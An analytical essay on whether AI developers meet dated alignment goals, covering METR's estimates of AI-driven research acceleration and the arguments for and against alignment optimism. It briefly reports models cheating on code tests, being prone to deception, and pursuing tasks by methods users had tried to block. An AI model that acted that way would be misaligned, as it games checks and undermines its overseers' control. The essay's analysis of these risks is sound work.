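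When Mowshowitz reviewed the new policy, he feared that Anthropic would no longer even consider a pause. The six-week delay counts against that, though it is much shorter than the old pledge might have required. The delay did not change his view of the overall strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objected to the idea that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and called the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

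### Whether other companies set dated alignment goals

GovAI counted 11 other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Unlike a roadmap, these frameworks mainly set out what a company will do if its models reach certain capabilities, without promising research results by a particular date. In March 2026 GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps too, which suggests that roadmaps were not yet common. Anthropic says its roadmap gives the public much more detail than existing laws require, so the others have no legal reason to copy it.

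OpenAI still has the four-year goal it announced in 2023, but no newer dated alignment goal has turned up. Its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher is a capability target. No dated alignment goal from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has turned up either. Any of these companies could have published one on its own site without attracting much attention.

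## What the record shows about optimism

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only leading developers that have set dates for alignment or interpretability goals, so the evidence about optimism is limited to a few goals at two companies. At least four explanations could explain how those goals have fared. The problem may be harder than the companies believed, a company may have stopped funding the work, the date may never have been meant as a forecast, or people may underestimate how long their own projects take. If the problem is harder than expected, the next date is doubtful too, but if funding was the cause, the first thing to check is the budget.

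### Four explanations

Anthropic's interpretability goal is the fairest test of difficulty, because the company has kept working on it. So far the results suggest that interpretability is hard. In *AuditBench*, internal tools added almost nothing on average, and Anthropic still calls its interpretability evidence exploratory. OpenAI's goal is a less fair test because the company disbanded the team. But other researchers carried on, and no company had the trusted set of techniques that Jan Leike wanted by mid-2025. However, AI agents now do well on alignment problems that come with a trusted score, though progress has been much slower on problems without one.

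Leike had told Filan that if alignment turned out to be much harder than he thought, the attempt would still be useful, because researchers disagreed so much about how hard it was. That is true only if the team has enough resources to make a serious attempt. Suppose an observer thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard or moderate, and that a well-funded team would meet its deadline 10% of the time if it is hard and 50% of the time if it is moderate. If a well-funded team misses, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. A team with no resources would miss either way, so the observer should stay at 50%.

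OpenAI's case is somewhere between the two. Its team existed for ten months, did not get the chips it asked for, and then lost both its leaders. Lack of money best explains why OpenAI stopped making visible progress towards the goal, but it cannot explain everything, because Anthropic hired Leike, paid for similar work and has not solved the problem either. Effort also explains better than difficulty why Anthropic fell short on part of its retired alignment goal, testing its own alignment arguments. This was mostly a matter of doing the work, and the company did less of it than it had intended.

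The third explanation, that the date was chosen for urgency, has the best support in what people said at the time. Leike gave urgency as one of his reasons for choosing four years. He was also trying to hire machine learning engineers who had never worked on alignment, and a near date probably helps persuade them that the problem is worth their time. Amodei likewise gave his real forecast, 5 to 10 years, separately from the 2027 goal. But this explanation fits any outcome, so it could be used to excuse any miss. Leike also said that the goal felt achievable, which makes it at least partly a forecast. A company that sets an ambitious date could avoid this confusion by publishing its estimated chance of meeting it. Anthropic did something close to this when it attached "high" or "moderate" confidence to its roadmap goals.

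The fourth explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take even when similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, and the average was 49 days, still less than the actual average.

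If OpenAI's project overran by the same proportion, it would finish around the start of 2030 instead of in July 2027. This estimate deserves little trust, because nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence. Thousands of students had already finished theses, so people knew that task was possible and how long it usually took.

A specific problem with alignment explains the record better than a general habit of optimism does. The planning fallacy predicts that a company will be late with most of its projects, and these companies have not been. Anthropic met two of its 2026 goals early and postponed a security goal because it had moved resources elsewhere. Outsiders did doubt the four-year goal far more than Leike did, which fits the theory, since people tend to be less optimistic about other people's projects than their own.

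The explanations can all be partly right. An urgent deadline and a loss of resources explain most of what happened at OpenAI, but the problem is hard enough that more chips alone probably wouldn't have let the company meet the deadline. Difficulty is the leading explanation for Anthropic's interpretability goal, although the company still has up to a year to meet it.

### Do companies meet capability targets more often?

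OpenAI says it has met its target for an automated research intern, while its alignment goal has no dedicated team and almost no chance of being met. However, the intern target is the only capability target in the table that has come due.

| Goal | Kind | Time allowed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: align superintelligence | Safety | 48 months | Open, almost certain to miss |
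| Anthropic: interpretability that detects most problems | Safety | 20 to 32 months | Open |
| Anthropic: Upholding Claude's Constitution | Safety | About 7 months | Retired, partly met |
| Anthropic: red-teaming better than the bug bounty | Safety | About 10 months | Met, on its own judgement |
| OpenAI: AI research intern | Capability | About 11 months | Met, on its own measurements |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Capability | About 29 months | Open |

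With one success in one attempt, we can be 95% confident only that the company meets more than 5% of such targets. Two safety goals have been settled, one a clear success and the other a partial failure, so the difference between the two kinds of goal could be due to chance.

The length of time allowed may matter more than the kind of goal. Both clear successes were targets set less than a year ahead. A company that sets a target eleven months ahead knows most of the steps needed to reach it, and can choose one that its existing plans will probably achieve. OpenAI's next capability target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a better comparison with the safety goals because it is further away and more ambitious.

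There are good reasons to expect capability targets to do better anyway. Product revenue funds the work, and researchers can use a benchmark to check quickly whether a change has helped. They can demonstrate a capability by having a system do a researcher's task, whereas a safety team often has to show that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent. Capability progress has also been surprisingly fast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below what outside evaluators later found at Anthropic. If forecasters are too cautious about capabilities and companies are too hopeful about alignment, there will be less time between solving alignment and reaching those capabilities than either group planned for.

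### The case for optimism

Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, remains optimistic. In January he published *Alignment is not solved* (2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He wrote that when he first argued this in 2022, nobody knew how the technology would develop, and in particular whether alignment would survive a large increase in reinforcement learning. Training a model to achieve results might have taught it to pursue its own goals and deceive people along the way. Some early models trained heavily in this way were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were prone to deception.

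*Jan Leike*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Leike's argument that developers are doing a pretty good job of aligning their current models. Once they are really confident in a system slightly below superintelligence, he argues, they can have it do the alignment research. This is essentially OpenAI's 2023 plan without the deadline.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules. It adds that the improvement has not been fast enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show the writer's intuitions instead of data. OpenAI's experience in September only partly supports the trend, since GPT-6 Astra was an improvement but its cancelled successor was not.

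Some optimists think the models' general character is evidence too. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argued that researchers have already learned something about the difficult parts of alignment, because intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. In the commenter's view, a model is fairly benign after learning from human text, and training would have to push very hard in the wrong direction to change that. The commenter doubted that reinforcement learning would ever push that hard.

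### The case against

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the essay for colleagues and published a version in November 2025 as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He began by agreeing with much of the optimists' case. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average person would want, he thought he would probably choose Claude, though it would be close.

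Hubinger worries about what comes next. Developers can still read most of what their models do and judge whether it is good, so they have not yet had to supervise systems much more capable than themselves. They also have limited evidence that models behave well for the right reasons, and a model's reasons determine how it will act in situations unlike its training. In his view, good behaviour today is weak evidence about whether these problems will turn out to be easy or very hard, because developers would see it in either case.

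Hubinger has not become more reassuring since. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

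*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum essay, reached a similar conclusion from a more hopeful starting point. Its author compared the person-years alignment might take with those of past engineering projects, and guessed that it would be harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. They had grown less pessimistic over five years because of what language models turned out to be like, but guessed that the work was only 10 to 20% done and would not be finished in time. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can think the problem is solvable and still expect to miss the deadline.

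People disagree more about the incidents of July 2026 than about the averages. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face largely as a failure of security and supervision, while Mowshowitz called it severe misalignment in *AI #178*. He argued that the models wanted to complete their tasks, even by methods they knew the user didn't intend and had tried to block. He accepted that better supervision would help for now, because the models were not yet trying very hard to hide what they did. If he is right, a model's average score can improve while its rare failures become more damaging, because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails.

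Leike and Hubinger both think that current models are fairly well aligned, that superintelligence is a harder problem, and that nobody has solved it. Both also value experiments on models with deliberately planted faults, which Hubinger calls "a testing ground for iteration" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. They disagree about how much success with systems that people can check should count as evidence about systems that people can't check. Leike's plan depends on that success carrying over at least one more step, to a system capable enough to do alignment research and trustworthy enough for people to believe its results. None of the 2026 successes tested that step.

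### When the capability arrives early

The date of a safety goal matters because the goal has to be met before a certain point in AI development. In November 2026, an outside group reported that one of the companies was approaching that point much faster than it had been a year earlier.

The evaluation non-profit METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval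 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop the trend in the next year. But METR found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team members disagreed about some of this.

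Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important part of the question.

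Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because they find better methods. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year before the speed-up. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so methods have to improve three times as fast. With other reasonable assumptions, the required speed-up in methods might be two or two and a half times.

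Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because the easiest ideas go first and each new one takes more work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. If each speed-up leads to further ones, the simplest extrapolation, which she presents as naive, reaches superintelligence within a year.

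A hypothetical example shows how such a speed-up affects a safety deadline. In October 2025, a company expects AI to gain a dangerous ability in October 2029 if progress continues at the same rate. It gives its safety team three years, until October 2028. The rate of progress then doubles immediately, so the ability arrives in October 2027, a year before the team's deadline. If AI also doubles the speed of the safety work, the team finishes in April 2027, six months before the ability arrives instead of the planned twelve. To finish before the ability arrives, the team needs to work more than 1.5 times as fast as planned.

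It is uncertain whether safety work will speed up that much. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and much of alignment research is hard to specify. Rodriguez also warns, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that as new generations of models arrive faster, there is less time to check that each is safe before it helps build the next.

Something like this has probably happened already. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. By the time its models reach that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made them much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. The roadmap goals for this are due in January and July 2027. Anthropic wrote in its early November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra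 thinks it already has. Anthropic can still meet both roadmap dates, but its models may already have reached the threshold that the goals were meant to precede.

One alternative to calendar dates is to tie each safety goal to a level of AI capability. *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, divides the company's work into periods before, during and after the arrival of AI that could replace people in all remote jobs. It puts getting interpretability "to the point of making strong assurances" in the first period. Such a goal comes due sooner if AI progress speeds up. But somebody has to decide when each period has begun, and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows that this can be as hard to agree on as whether a goal has been met.

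The other answer is to slow capability down. On 12 September 2026, while METR's staff were still at Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for an extra year or two so that safety work could catch up, and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes him. His main concern was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

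In 2025 Amodei asked mainly for faster safety research, and now he also wants slower capability research. The new request amounts to an admission that the existing schedule does not leave enough time. It is hard to reconcile with the hope behind the 2027 goal, that interpretability could win its race with model intelligence, though he does not appear to have given up that goal.

Delaying a release may not gain much of this time. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz republished, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The delay gave other companies time to fix their security, but Anthropic could keep using the models itself, and METR traced the recent speed-up to unreleased models. Only a delay in training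 or internal use would hold back the process that worries Amodei, so Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model until January is more relevant to the problem than the delayed release.

### How much weight the record can bear

Self-grading is a bigger weakness than it first seems, because a company's public account can differ from its private one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

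METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was the more comfortable of two defensible readings. Companies that grade their own goals will probably show the same tendency, so an admitted miss, such as Anthropic's on red-teaming its alignment arguments, is stronger evidence than a claimed success. Outside review helps, and after METR reviewed the same section of the February report, it expected Anthropic to revise its public text (METR, 2026).

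Vague wording makes the largest goals the hardest to judge. A miss on the interpretability goal could depend on how one reads "most", making it impossible to say how much of the miss was due to optimism. The goals are also not independent, because Leike helped set OpenAI's goal and now works at Anthropic, and the two companies use similar methods. If both goals fail, that is weaker evidence of optimism than two independent failures would be. The sample leaves out companies that missed private deadlines or never dared to set one.

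The two dates that matter most have not passed. OpenAI's looks out of reach, but Anthropic's is harder to predict, because the speed-up that threatens the goal could also help to meet it. AI agents are good at improving a measurable score, and the share of planted faults that an interpretability tool finds can serve as one. If agents raised that share quickly in 2027, the researchers who doubted the date would have been wrong about the tools, but they could still be right that nobody knows how well the tools work on faults that no one planted.
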